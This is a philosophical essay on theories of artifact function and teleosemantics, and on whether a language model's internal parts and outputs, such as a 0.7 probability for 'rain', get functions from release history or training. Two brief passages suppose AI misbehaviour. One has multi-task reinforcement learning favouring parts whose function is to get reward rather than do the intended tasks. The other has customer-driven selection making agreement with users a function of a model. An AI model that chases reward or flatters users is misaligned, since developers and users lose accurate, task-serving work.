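Under Preston's definition, storage is still not the function of a fire escape, since nobody built more fire escapes because tenants stored things on them. But this case makes it hard to see how escape became the function. An etiologist could suggest that lawmakers kept requiring fire escapes because enough people had used them to get out. That may be true, but the function of a fire escape seems clear even to someone who knows nothing about the history of the requirement.

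Bamford also argues that people copy an artifact because they expect it to work, not just because it worked before. If a country is about to adopt the metric system, past success will not keep manufacturers making rulers marked in inches. This shows that past success is not sufficient for copying, but etiologists needn't claim that it is. When people do keep copying an artifact, its past success usually explains why they expect it to work.

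Artifacts that never work are harder for the theory to explain. Preston revised her definition in 2013 so that an effect can explain patterns of use whether or not the artifact produces it. Bamford offers baldness lotions as a counterexample, since they sold well but grew no hair. Hair growth that never happened cannot explain the sales. If the buyers' hopes explain them instead, then the function depends on what people intended after all.

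### Hunting dogs and forks

Eaton defends the etiological theory against the common objection that it suits hearts but not spoons, because natural selection works without a plan and people make spoons on purpose. Her examples are bio-artifacts, living things that people have shaped through breeding. According to her, breeders produced the Basset Hound to track small game, and its long ears helped by trapping scent. That effect explains why the breed has such ears, so trapping scent was their function. Although breeders chose which dogs to mate, the ears got their function the same way a wild animal's ears do.

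On Eaton's account, the function of the ears need not be something the breeders intended. Suppose they mated the best trackers each year without knowing what made them good, and ears grew longer because long-eared dogs tracked better. The ears would still be for trapping scent, even if the breeders had no view about ears.

The example also shows how a thing's function can change while the thing stays the same. Few Americans now hunt with Basset Hounds, and breeders keep the long ears because people find them cute, so the function of the ears is now to look cute. Similarly, the main function of the cigarette lighter socket in cars is now to power portable devices.

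Eaton thinks ordinary artifacts develop in much the same way. Early forks had two widely spaced tines, which suited carving and serving. People added a third tine and then a fourth, which made forks better for carrying food to the mouth, and kept copying the versions they found useful. An artifact succeeds if some members of a society value what it does, whether or not its maker intended it to do that. Forks have no genes and do not reproduce themselves, and she says an evolutionary account of artifacts must allow for such differences. But she thinks the basic features of artificial selection still apply.

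MacIntyre reports an objection by Cummins to the whole approach, which is that selection operates among variants that already do the same thing. All wings enable flight, so enabling flight cannot explain why one kind of wing spread at the expense of another. This is a difficulty for theories that depend on competition, but it may matter less for artifacts. Artiga points out that his umbrella would have the same function if no other type of umbrella had ever existed. People would still copy it because it kept them dry.

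### Two functions in one spoon

Millikan, unlike Preston, also gives makers' intentions a place in her theory. She starts from devices whose job is to produce something that suits the circumstances. In an example that MacIntyre explains, a chameleon's skin contains a mechanism for matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If it sits on a brown rock, the mechanism turns the skin brown, and that colour has the function of matching that rock, even if no earlier chameleon ever turned quite that shade. The colour gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, and Millikan calls this a derived proper function.

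She treats an intention as another product of this kind. The brain's mechanisms for forming intentions have their own evolutionary history, and an intention to open cans has the function of getting cans opened, normally by leading someone to make a can opener. The can opener has the derived proper function of opening cans, even if it is the first of its kind and never works.

Millikan, then, will often agree with an intentionalist about what a newly invented artifact is for. They differ over why the maker's intention should set a standard at all. An intentionalist may take it as basic that intentions set standards, but Millikan explains this by what intentions have done in the past.

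A copied artifact can have both a direct and a derived proper function. In an ordinary spoon the two are the same, because earlier spoons carried food and the cutler wants this one to carry food too. But suppose a practical joker uses a mould of a teaspoon to cast a copy in gallium, a metal that melts at about 30 degrees Celsius, so that it will melt in a guest's tea. The copy has the shape of spoons that were good for stirring, and it exists partly because they were good for stirring, since otherwise the guest would not think of putting it in her cup. So it has the direct proper function of stirring and the derived proper function of melting.

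On this theory, we must say which function we mean before we can say whether the spoon is working. If it melts, it fails at stirring but does what the joker made it to do. If the metal is impure and the spoon doesn't melt, the trick fails but the guest can use the spoon to stir.

A user's purpose does not give the object a new function. According to MacIntyre, Millikan assigns that purpose to the user's behaviour. When the linguist measures a novel with a network, measuring is a function of her behaviour, and the network does not acquire that function from her alone.

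Preston objected that too many things would have derived functions. In her example, which MacIntyre reports, noses would acquire the function of holding up spectacles because spectacles use noses to do their job. Millikan replied that she had never counted such uses as proper functions. Roloff goes further in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* and argues that every theory based on selected effects needs derived functions.

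### The prototype objection

Vermaas and Houkes, among others, object that a working prototype seems to have a function even though it was not copied from anything earlier. If functions came only from a history of copying, the first zipper would have had no function.

Millikan can say that a prototype has a derived function, which comes from its designer's intentions. Bamford thinks this concedes the point, because the intentions then explain the function. He is right about prototypes, but Millikan still explains the functions of intentions themselves by their history of selection.

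Preston rejects derived functions and accepts the odd conclusion that a wholly new artifact has no proper function. On this view, a prototype can opener that works has a role function in the wider system of storing food in cans, but one that doesn't work has no function at all. That seems wrong, because an inventor who takes the failed prototype back to the workshop surely thinks it isn't yet doing what it is for.

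Preston makes this easier to accept by pointing out that most inventions are earlier artifacts with small changes, which she allows to count as copies. But this works only for functions the earlier artifacts already had. Eaton mentions a French device that recorded sound some twenty years before Edison's phonograph but could not play it back. Even if the phonograph was a modified copy of that device, playing sound back was new, so the phonograph could not have inherited that function from it.

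Françoise Longy offers another answer, based on how engineers test prototypes. In her example, a laboratory tests several triggers for car airbags in simulated crashes, and one of them, M12, wins. The engineers have selected M12 for something it actually did, which could give it a function before it has any descendants. Bamford asks why anyone would test M12 this way unless it was already an airbag trigger. He adds that the manufacturer may prefer a rival that is cheaper to install. The selection Longy describes seems to come too late to explain what the untested prototype was for. Her proposal is more convincing for the tested trigger that goes into cars.

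Artiga tries to keep the insights of both sides in his Dual-Aspect Theory. An effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if it meets two conditions:

1. People have reproduced things of this type partly because they had the effect.
2. Someone with control over the thing designs it, makes it or intends to use it for that effect.

Hammers meet both conditions for driving nails. An object that meets only one condition probably still has a function, but a marginal one. The first zipper met only the second condition. A totem pole that strengthens a group's identity may meet only the first, if people keep making such poles because of this effect without realising it. Because control is required, nobody can turn the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest by deciding at home that it is one.

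Unlike Houkes and Vermaas, Artiga does not require any physical support for a function. On Artiga's account, a homeopathic remedy can be for treating an illness even when the dilution is one part in 10⁴⁰⁰. The nazar and the matchstick spacecraft likewise both have marginal functions that they cannot perform. A drawback of this account is that matchsticks can be for space travel if someone builds with them for that purpose.

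A critic might say that this is two theories joined by "or", since either condition is enough. Artiga replies that a penguin is a less typical bird but still a bird in the same sense. Capraru also wants a unified account, and in *Teleological functional explanations* offers a single clause that covers functions from both evolution and human intention. Unity is harder to maintain in cases like the gallium spoon, which would have marginal functions of both stirring and melting. The Dual-Aspect Theory doesn't specify which one determines whether the spoon is defective.

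### Released models as a line of copies

A commercial language model fits the idea of copying better than a spoon does. Its weights are numbers in a file, and if one had been different in the original, it would have been different in every copy. Companies copy popular versions onto more machines and retire others. Suppose a company makes more copies of a version because the earlier copies answered customers' questions well. On Millikan's theory, answering questions is then a direct proper function of the new copies, and a copy that produces nonsense because its file is corrupted is malfunctioning.

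The next version often isn't a copy in this sense, because engineers may train it from fresh random weights. But they are likely to reuse much of the previous version's code, design and training text. MacIntyre explains how Millikan deals with the same problem in biology. A child's heart is not a copy of a parent's heart, but copies of the parents' genes produced it, which is enough to make the hearts a family. If engineers reuse a recipe because the models it produced answered questions well, the successive versions plausibly form a family too.

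The first model made by a really new method would be a prototype and raise the same difficulties as the first zipper. Developers often train several candidates and release the one that does best in testing, which closely resembles Longy's tests.

Cummins's objection also applies here. If all the rival models can answer questions, customers may choose between them on price, and the ability to answer questions won't explain why they chose one over the others. But it still explains why anyone pays to copy such models. As with the umbrella, that seems to be enough to make answering questions a function of the models.

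On the etiological theory, a product can also have functions that no one at the company wanted. Suppose the company keeps whichever version customers return to most often, and they return most often to the one that agrees with them. After several releases, agreeing with customers is part of why the current version exists. It is therefore a function of the product, much as strengthening group identity is a function of the totem pole. On a simple intentionalist theory, it would be a side effect because no one intended it.

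A model's function can shift, as the Basset Hound's did. A company might at first copy a model because it writes good code, and years later copy it only because people like its tone. If the company instead merely leaves an old copy running because it fears complaints, the case is closer to Boorse's hornet. The model survives because of its effect on people, but there is no new line of copies to give it a function.

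Whether the 0.7 a network assigns to "rain" has the function of being accurate depends on why developers kept making networks of that kind. If they reused a design because earlier networks gave accurate probabilities for text, then giving accurate probabilities is a function of networks with that design. An inaccurate 0.7 is then a defect, even if nobody at the company still cares about accuracy.

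Developers may have cared only about the chatbots they later made from these networks. Accuracy could still be a function if accurate probabilities helped make those chatbots good. So the engineer who chose log loss only because it trains well could give her network an accuracy function without intending to, if she copied a design that had survived for this reason.

### Why the parts need a history of their own

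Copying a model file copies everything in it, including weights that do nothing useful. Similarly, every new heart makes a thumping sound as well as pumping blood. So we cannot infer that any particular part of a model has a function just because the model belongs to a successful product line.

The cluster of units that tracks the grammatical subject of a sentence can get a direct proper function from release history only if having the cluster affected which models people copied. All copies of a single version have the same cluster, so there is nothing to compare within a version. Different versions might provide a comparison, but when engineers train a new version from random weights, they do not copy the old cluster into it.

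Developers might reuse a recipe that reliably produces such clusters, just as genes reliably produce hearts. Nobody at the company would need to know about the clusters, just as the breeders did not need to know about ears. But models with the clusters must have done better than models without them, and developers must have kept the recipe partly for that reason. Sales figures and decisions about which version to retire are unlikely to establish this, since they concern whole models that differ in many ways at once. Training adjusts individual weights long before anyone releases the model, so a history that gives functions to the model's parts is more likely to be found in training.

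## Whether training gives a network functions of its own

No engineer planned the cluster of units that tracks the grammatical subject of a sentence. Training produced it by changing the network's weights a very large number of times, each time in a direction that lowered the loss on the text at hand. If the cluster exists because it helped to lower the loss, it seems to have a function on an etiological theory. We can call this a training-conferred function. It would not depend on what people deploy the network to do. Nor would it depend on anyone's beliefs about the cluster, which Hurshman thought engineers lack.

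### Learning as a source of functions

The idea that learning creates functions is older than language models. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske asks how the fact that a brain state indicates something could explain what an animal does. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a tone is sounding. Before training, some state in its brain already occurred whenever the tone did, but it didn't affect the rat's movements. The food connects that state to pressing because the state occurs with the tone. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state as a cause of the movement, and the state now has the function of indicating the tone. It is therefore in error if something else, such as a passing truck, later triggers it without the tone.

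Dretske contrasts such cases with a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the furnace on. The strip controls the furnace because it indicates temperature, but an engineer made that connection, whereas the rat's connection came from its own history. A neural network falls between the two cases, because an algorithm makes the connections and engineers choose what the algorithm rewards.

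Justin Garson's generalized selected effects theory is a version of the etiological view on which a thing can have a function without belonging to a lineage. A growing brain forms more synapses (connections between nerve cells) than it keeps, and their activity affects which ones survive. A synapse has no offspring, but on Garson's theory, if it survived at the expense of others because of something it did, doing that is its function.

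Garson adds that the things in question must form a population, a requirement meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, yet nobody thinks that resisting waves is their function. Garson argues that one rock's survival makes no difference to another's, so the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense.

On Nicholas Shea's theory, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a system has the function of producing an outcome if it produces that outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if some process has stabilised this behaviour because of its consequences. The process need not involve competition. It can be natural selection or learning from feedback. A child who practises throwing a ball into a basket keeps the movements that worked, so getting the ball in becomes the function of those movements.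 *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory for machine learning because theories that rely only on evolutionary history have trouble with systems that never evolved.

### From learning animals to networks

The most direct application to language models is in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which discusses teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. On their view, training is a kind of artificial selection. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do, so the function of a configuration of weights comes from its role in minimising the loss.

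They also think that training on words can select for more than a knowledge of words. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a network predict the next word of a physics textbook. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activity to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board.

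The editing experiment shows what these internal states do now, which is enough for a role function, but it does not directly show why they are there. Still, the network presumably started from random weights and was trained only to predict moves, so it is hard to see what besides this training could explain states that match the board so well.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). They hold that a model's internal state can be about something outside language only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Their preferred evidence is fine-tuning, the further training that rewards a chatbot for accurate answers, among other things. A state that helps the model give true answers persists through this training because of the information it carries.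 They think text prediction alone may sometimes be enough too, most plausibly in restricted domains such as board games.

In their blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the requirement as selection for helping the system to persist or reproduce. This suits animals better than networks. A frog that keeps missing flies dies, but training responds to a network's wrong predictions only by making larger corrections to it. It seems better to say that training preserves or removes parts of the network, and to ask what those parts did.

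Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank's neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a customer named Lucie a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, the same initial program could have ended up judging people's political affiliation, so inspecting that program would not tell Lucie why 550 is a credit score. Cappelen and Dever use functions more narrowly than the others do. They use the system's causal history to explain how an output can be about the property of being high risk, and its function to explain how the output applies that property to Lucie.

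### One step of training

Cappelen and Dever describe training as making small changes to the weights and checking whether those changes would have lowered the error. The usual method calculates the change directly, without the trial and error this description suggests.

Suppose "rain" and "snow" are the only possible next tokens, the network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the text continues with "rain". The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.511. The slope of the loss is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the score of "rain" and +0.4 for the score of "snow". Training moves each score against its slope, by the slope times a step size. With a step size of 1, the score for "rain" goes up by 0.4 and the score for "snow" goes down by 0.4. The odds of "rain" were 1.5 to 1, and they become

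1.5 × e^0.8 = 3.34 to 1,

which is a probability of 0.769. The loss on this text falls to 0.262.

In a real network, training changes the weights that produce the scores. If a unit with activity a contributes to the score for "rain" through a weight w, the slope of the loss with respect to w is −0.4a. A unit with an activity of 0.5 gives a slope of −0.2. A unit with no activity on this sentence gives a slope of zero, so its weight doesn't change. The slope for each weight therefore depends on how active its unit was when the network made its prediction.

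The training algorithm never tried out several versions of the network and kept the best. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as the main difference from natural selection, where mutations are random. They think the difference does not matter, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They are probably right about randomness, since hearts would still be for pumping blood if useful mutations had been more common than harmful ones.

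Timing is a bigger problem, because etiological functions depend on past effects, and a weight that has just moved to a new value has had no effects at that value. The weight moved because the algorithm calculated that a small change in that direction would help, which is more like foresight than a record of success.

A single step can also make the network less accurate. If writers continue this sentence with "rain" six times in ten, the network's original probability of 0.6 was exactly right. Moving to 0.769 lowers the loss on the text that came up, but it raises the average loss over all such texts from 0.673 to 0.744. Engineers use much smaller steps so that the effects of many texts can balance, which happens only at the true frequency of 0.6. A long series of steps settles at the accurate probability, so any function of being accurate has to come from the series.

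Over many training steps, the weights do come to reflect their past effects, because each new value contributes to later predictions and later adjustments depend on how those predictions turn out. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at every step. If the proportion is 0.003%, a weight will lose half its size in about 23,000 steps unless updates that reduce the loss counteract the decay. A weight that stays large through a much longer run does so because those updates kept restoring it. Its past effects then help to explain why it is still there, as an etiological theory requires.

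### Whether selection needs rivals

Another common worry is that natural selection works on populations, whereas training usually produces one network. This is not a problem for Dretske's or Shea's theory. Dretske's rat did not have to outcompete other rats for its brain state to acquire a function, and on Shea's theory, feedback that stabilised a way of behaving is enough for a function.

But a theory that doesn't require rivals has to explain why a soap film has no function. The film returns to its shape after a small disturbance, much as the network's probability returns to 0.6. Shea can reply that the film has not learned to respond to anything. Training gives a network a way of responding to sentences, including new ones, and feedback on its earlier responses explains why it responds that way.

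Millikan's theory requires copying, and training may provide that too. Each training step produces a network that is nearly a copy of the previous one. If a weight had been slightly higher before the step, it would normally have been slightly higher afterward. Her theory also requires a comparison with things that lack the feature, which could be earlier stages of the same network, before the subject-tracking cluster formed.

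For Garson, the natural population to consider is the parts inside the network. Unlike the rocks on the beach, these parts affect each other's chances of being strengthened or kept. When the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.6 and "rain" comes next, training strengthens the contribution of every active unit that feeds the word's score, in proportion to the remaining 0.4. Once some group of units has raised the probability to 0.99, the remainder is only 0.01, so other groups that might have learned the same thing are barely strengthened. Weight decay then weakens them.

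Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which something like this seems to have happened. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it had learned a general method, and the parts that had memorised answers then disappeared. This resembles Garson's synapses quite closely, since the network had two ways of getting the same answers and kept one of them.

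Not all training looks like this. Garson distinguishes selection among existing connections from the building of new ones in response to activity, and on his theory only selection gives functions. Training may well build some useful parts without displacing anything. Garson would then have to say that if two clusters do the same job in two networks, but only one of them had a rival, only that one has a function. Artiga's umbrella example suggests that this is a mistake, because the umbrella would have its function even without rivals.

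Reinforcement learning provides variants in a more literal sense, because the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward than average. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 1% of the time, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. On average, a simple version of the method raises the score for the right answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward:

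0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099.

If engineers instead showed the model the right answer and trained it on log loss, the push would be 0.99, a hundred times as strong. Reinforcement learning is slow here because it can reward only what the model produces. Biologists use the same product, share times advantage, to calculate how fast a type spreads through a population, although in their case the product is the change in the share itself.

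More varied training might also favour strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. If engineers divide training equally among ten kinds of task, a trick that works in only one can earn rewards in a tenth of the training, while a strategy that works in all ten can earn them throughout. If a strategy's function is whatever made it spread, a model trained this way could have parts whose function is to get reward, even though its developers wanted it to do the tasks.

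### Parts that persist without helping

Training also preserves things that don't help. A weight may keep roughly its initial random value because changing it makes no difference to the loss. The cluster that tracks grammatical subjects might also slightly raise the probability of formal words, in which case strengthening the tracking would have strengthened this side effect too. Or a part might have been useful early in training and then become redundant, like the memorised sums in the addition network.

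These cases don't refute the view that training gives functions, because the view doesn't imply that everything in a trained network has one. A heart makes a thumping sound, for example, but its function is to pump blood. The cases do show that we cannot identify functions just by examining a finished network. Researchers can switch off a part and measure how much the loss rises, or edit a network's activity and observe the effect, as they did with Othello-GPT. These experiments show what a part contributes now, but not why it is there.

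Developers can get much better evidence about why a cluster grew in a network than biologists can get about why hearts evolved. They can save the weights at regular intervals during training and run the same test on each saved version. If switching off the cluster raised the loss throughout the period in which the cluster grew, that is good evidence that it grew because it lowered the loss. Developers can also repeat the training with the cluster suppressed.

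It is less clear what counts as a part. The same units can help track subjects, recognise French and close brackets, and training may strengthen a single weight for all these reasons. In that case the function probably belongs to a pattern of activity across many units, and it may be hard to say where one pattern ends and another begins.

Even if training gives networks functions, they may be too common to be interesting. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, compares a language model to a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature by responding to the size, duration and rate of change of the error. Engineers adjust the controller's settings until it works, so those settings are also there because they guided successful behaviour. Kryszak asks what the difference is, since people judge the success in both cases.

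There may be no difference when it comes to having a function. It seems harmless to say that the controller's settings are for keeping the oven at the right temperature. Their history explains this as well as an engineer's intentions do if she chose them by hand, and better if the controller adjusted them automatically. In either case, the function implies very little about minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly deny that a system with contentful states must have a mind or understand language.

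### Which effect training selected

A useful part usually has several effects. The cluster tracks the subject of a sentence. This helps the network choose between "is" and "are", which lowers the loss. We don't have to pick one of these effects as the function, because each produces the next. Likewise, a heart pumps blood, which delivers oxygen and so keeps the animal alive.

Other descriptions of the cluster's function can fit its training history equally well. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is also the first noun. If this were true of every sentence in the training text, a cluster that tracked first nouns would have lowered the loss just as much as one that tracked subjects. Suppose the network is then given "In the cabinet the keys" and assigns a high probability to "is". The cluster has failed only if its function was to track subjects, and its training history doesn't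 determine whether it was.

The same problem arises for animals. Goldstein and Levinstein mention toads, whose visual states respond to small, dark, moving things and evolved because they helped toads catch flies. Philosophers disagree about whether such a state represents flies or anything small, dark and moving. Real text partly solves the problem for the network, because it contains many sentences whose subject is not the first noun, and a cluster that tracked first nouns would have led to worse predictions on all of them. But the training text will always leave some differences untested.

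Sometimes no familiar description fits well. Goldstein and Levinstein report evidence that Othello-GPT chooses moves partly through many narrow rules, rather than only through a general model of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly "alien", because training may favour distinctions that people do not draw. If so, "tracks the grammatical subject" may be only our closest description of what the cluster was selected to do.

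This uncertainty is about what the cluster represents. On either description, training kept the cluster because it lowered the loss. The criterion of selection is also clearer for networks than for animals, because engineers wrote it down as a formula, whereas biologists have to work out from fragmentary evidence what made an animal's ancestors successful.

### Selection for good text

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves real selection but objects to what it selects for. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the detector is tested against the same world it is supposed to track. A language model's training tests only its text. Human raters may reward factual accuracy, but the model receives only a number based on their opinion of a piece of writing. He concludes that the model gets its connection with the world from the raters.

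He imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars. Their use of the word "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a lethal vacuum. The model keeps producing advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers have written.

Other critics agree that training involves the wrong kind of selection. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) endorses Patrick Butlin's view that next-token prediction alone does not plausibly give a model functions that involve the world. In support, it imagines a model trained on a sophisticated but meaningless artificial language. It adds that fine-tuning is too marginal to supply such functions, because most of a model's impressive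 abilities come from pretraining. That was a reasonable description of early chatbots, but Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has since become increasingly central to what models can do.

Cojocariu's Mars example is persuasive about what the model tracks, but it gives no reason to deny that the model's parts have functions. A part that helps a network predict a meaningless language still persists because it helps with prediction. Cojocariu grants that training selects for linguistic adequacy, and that is the relevant kind of success if the 0.7 for "rain" is an estimate of how often writers continue a sentence that way. His objection would be much more serious against treating the 0.7 as the chance that it had rained.

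Cojocariu also emphasises that a frog's mistakes can kill it, while a language model has no life to lose. This could matter to whether an aim belongs to the model, but a risk of death seems too strong a condition on functions. No one goes hungry because a child misses the basket or a synapse loses its place. Cojocariu could answer that the throw and the synapse both belong to a living body with needs, but then his argument would depend on the body, not on the kind of selection.

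### What the parts of a network trained on log loss are for

If training confers functions, then the parts of a pretrained network that persisted because they lowered the log loss have the function of lowering it, whether or not anyone knows about them. It is hard to treat accuracy as a mere side effect of that function. No weight can change the entropy of the text, so a part that lowered the average loss must have reduced the divergence, which means it made the probabilities more accurate.

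This argument depends on training the network on new text throughout. If training repeats the same texts many times, a part of the network can lower the loss by memorising them, without making the network more accurate about how people write in general. The function of such a part would be to match those particular texts. If a part keeps lowering the loss on new texts, there is a stronger case that its function is accuracy about that kind of writing.

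On Millikan's theory, the 0.7 for "rain" could have a function even though it is an output rather than a part of the network, and even if the network has never produced it for this sentence before. A chameleon's new shade of brown has a function in the same way. If the function of some parts of the network is to produce probabilities that match how writers continue sentences, then the function of the 0.7 is to match how they continue this one. It fails at this if they write "rain" only four times in ten. The 0.7 would have this function even if the engineer had chosen log loss only because it trains smoothly.

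However, one could object that training selected the parts for reducing inaccuracy, not for eliminating it. Suppose the network once gave "rain" a probability of 0.9 in this sentence, and a group of units lowered it to 0.7. If the true frequency is 0.4, this change reduces the average loss from 1.424 to 0.865. The units have done what training kept them for, so it seems harsh to call their output defective.

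The best reply is that further training on fresh examples would have continued to push the 0.7 down, on average, until it reached 0.4 and the average loss reached 0.673. The error remains because training ended or because the network lacked the capacity to do better, not because the error ever helped. This is a good reason to count 0.4 as better than 0.7 by the network's own history of selection, but a weaker reason to call every probability short of perfect accuracy a malfunction.

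## Whether a made thing's aboutness is always borrowed

Engineers chose the penalty that training used to shape the network. So even if training gave the network's parts functions, someone could say that any standard by which the 0.7 for "rain" falls short is still borrowed from the engineers. Since about 1980, philosophers have argued over a very similar claim about intentionality, or aboutness.

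In *Minds and Machines*, an interview in Philosophy Now, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a map of Dublin, which is about the layout of the city's streets. His thoughts as he answers the interviewer are also about something. He says many people feel that thoughts have their aboutness originally, while the map only derives its aboutness from somewhere else.

### Thirsty people, thirsty lawns

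John Searle distinguishes three cases in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), using remarks about thirst. When a person who has drunk nothing all day says that she is thirsty, her thirst is intrinsically a desire for a drink. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" really does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but it gets its meaning from French speakers, so its intentionality is derived. When a gardener says that his lawn is thirsty, the lawn only behaves as if it wanted water. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and he does not count it as intentionality at all.

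This matters for language models because things with derived intentionality can still be wrong. A map is wrong if it misplaces a Dublin street, but a brown lawn isn't wrong about anything. Someone who thinks a model's outputs have derived intentionality can call them inaccurate, while someone who thinks they have only as-if intentionality can do so only as a figure of speech.

John Haugeland gives a strong reason to think that some aboutness must be original. In *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990), he imagines two people who agree on a secret signal. The signal means something only because of their agreement. The agreement might in turn get its content from something else, but this can't go on forever, just as there can't be photocopies of photocopies with no original. Likewise, the map of Dublin is ink on paper, and it would not be about Dublin if nobody had ever made or read it as a map.

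This argument seems sound, but it establishes only that if anything has borrowed aboutness, something else must have aboutness that it did not borrow. It doesn't follow that only living minds can have unborrowed aboutness, or that a made thing never could.

### The two-bitser and the survival machine

Dennett thinks the contrast between original and derived intentionality is a mistake. His main argument is in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. He starts with the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a two-bitser ("two bits" is slang for a quarter). When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state, and we call these cases mistakes. According to Dennett, it is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs,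 only because its designers, owners and users intend it to be one.

Suppose someone then installs the detector in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as a US quarter. The detector goes into state Q for the same coins as before, but now quarter-balboas are the right coins to accept, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The meaning of Q has changed even though nothing inside the detector is different.

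Searle's side can accept all of this. Dennett recalls that when he proposed discussing such a machine, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the case irrelevant because artifacts have only derived intentionality. So Dennett treats people the same way. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas they sometimes meet in their marshes. So far the gas has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug too. Whether they are wrong depends on whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that general kind, and nothing in their past behaviour or present habits settles that. Dennett's opponents think there must still be a fact about what the tribe means. He thinks there is none, just as there is no fact about what Q means apart from what people want the detector for.

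He then imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by sleeping until then in a refrigerated capsule. To protect the capsule, you build a robot that carries it around, finds energy and avoids danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, so you have to design it to form its own plans, and it may eventually do things you would never have wanted. By the standard Fodor applied to the vending machine, the robot's apparent seeing and planning still have only derived intentionality, because you built it to serve your purposes.

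But Richard Dawkins had already described human beings similarly, as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's origin makes its aboutness derived, ours must be derived too, from natural selection. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes Dennett's conclusion that a shopping list in the head has "no more intrinsic intentionality" than one on paper.

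In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this step as too radical, since biologists don't dispute the facts behind it. He adds that biologists do dispute how important those facts are. If people and the robot are alike in the relevant way, though, a reader who is sure that the aboutness of her own thoughts isn't merely borrowed could conclude the same about the robot's.

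### What Searle could answer

Searle could deny that natural selection has any real intentionality. On his threefold distinction, Mother Nature wants things only in the as-if sense that a lawn does, and nothing can derive real aboutness from as-if intentionality. Dennett insists that the intentionality of natural selection is just as real as ours, but Nanay remarks that most biologists would be scandalised by that phrase. Harnad (2009) reports in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* that Fodor later made the stronger claim that only minds can select, and that Darwin's comparison with animal breeders was therefore misleading.

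If Fodor is right, our aboutness isn't borrowed from a selector, because no mind selected our ancestors. But a network's aboutness could still be borrowed from the engineers who chose what its training would reward.

Searle could also say that evolution produced brains without lending their states any meaning, much as it produced stomachs without doing our digesting for us. Nanay makes the logical point behind this answer: being explained by something external is necessary for being derived, but not sufficient. But a defender of the robot can say the same. You produced the robot, but perhaps its states now have meaning because of how it works. Searle would reply that running a program, any program, is not enough to produce a mind. If that is right, the robot lacks original aboutness because of the kind of thing it is, not because somebody built it.

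Nanay himself objects that natural selection may not explain our traits in the way Dennett needs. Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, one with a useful mutation. The other dies young, and the survivor passes the trait on to a daughter. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if the other offspring had lived. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain such traits when it is cumulative, with each round building on the results of earlier ones.

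Sober's argument doesn't carry over to training, whoever is right about animals. Training changes the weights directly, so it helps explain why the network has the weights it does. If an outside explanation were enough to make aboutness derived, a network's aboutness would be derived even if ours were not.

### From origin to ownership

The claim that the network's accuracy aim is merely borrowed depends on an inference:

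1. The engineers caused the network's outputs to have the function of being accurate.
2. So that function is only the engineers'.

This doesn't follow as it stands. A doctor who vaccinates a child makes her immune to measles, but the immunity is the child's, and it would remain even if the doctor came to regret the vaccination. Haugeland's secret signal is different. If two people have agreed that a lamp in the window means "come over", and tomorrow they agree that it means "stay away", the lamp's meaning changes although nobody has touched it.

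The inference needs the premise that a function, like the signal's meaning and unlike the immunity, consists in what the makers or users have in mind and doesn't just result from it. The word "only" also requires that nothing else, such as a history of copying, gives the thing the same function.

An intentionalist accepts the premise, since on her theory functions come from people's intentions and plans. An etiologist rejects it because she thinks the network's function depends on the history that gave it that function. Engineers may have set up that history, but on her theory the function does not depend on what they had in mind. So calling the network's aim "derived" does not settle whose it is unless we already have a theory of where functions come from.

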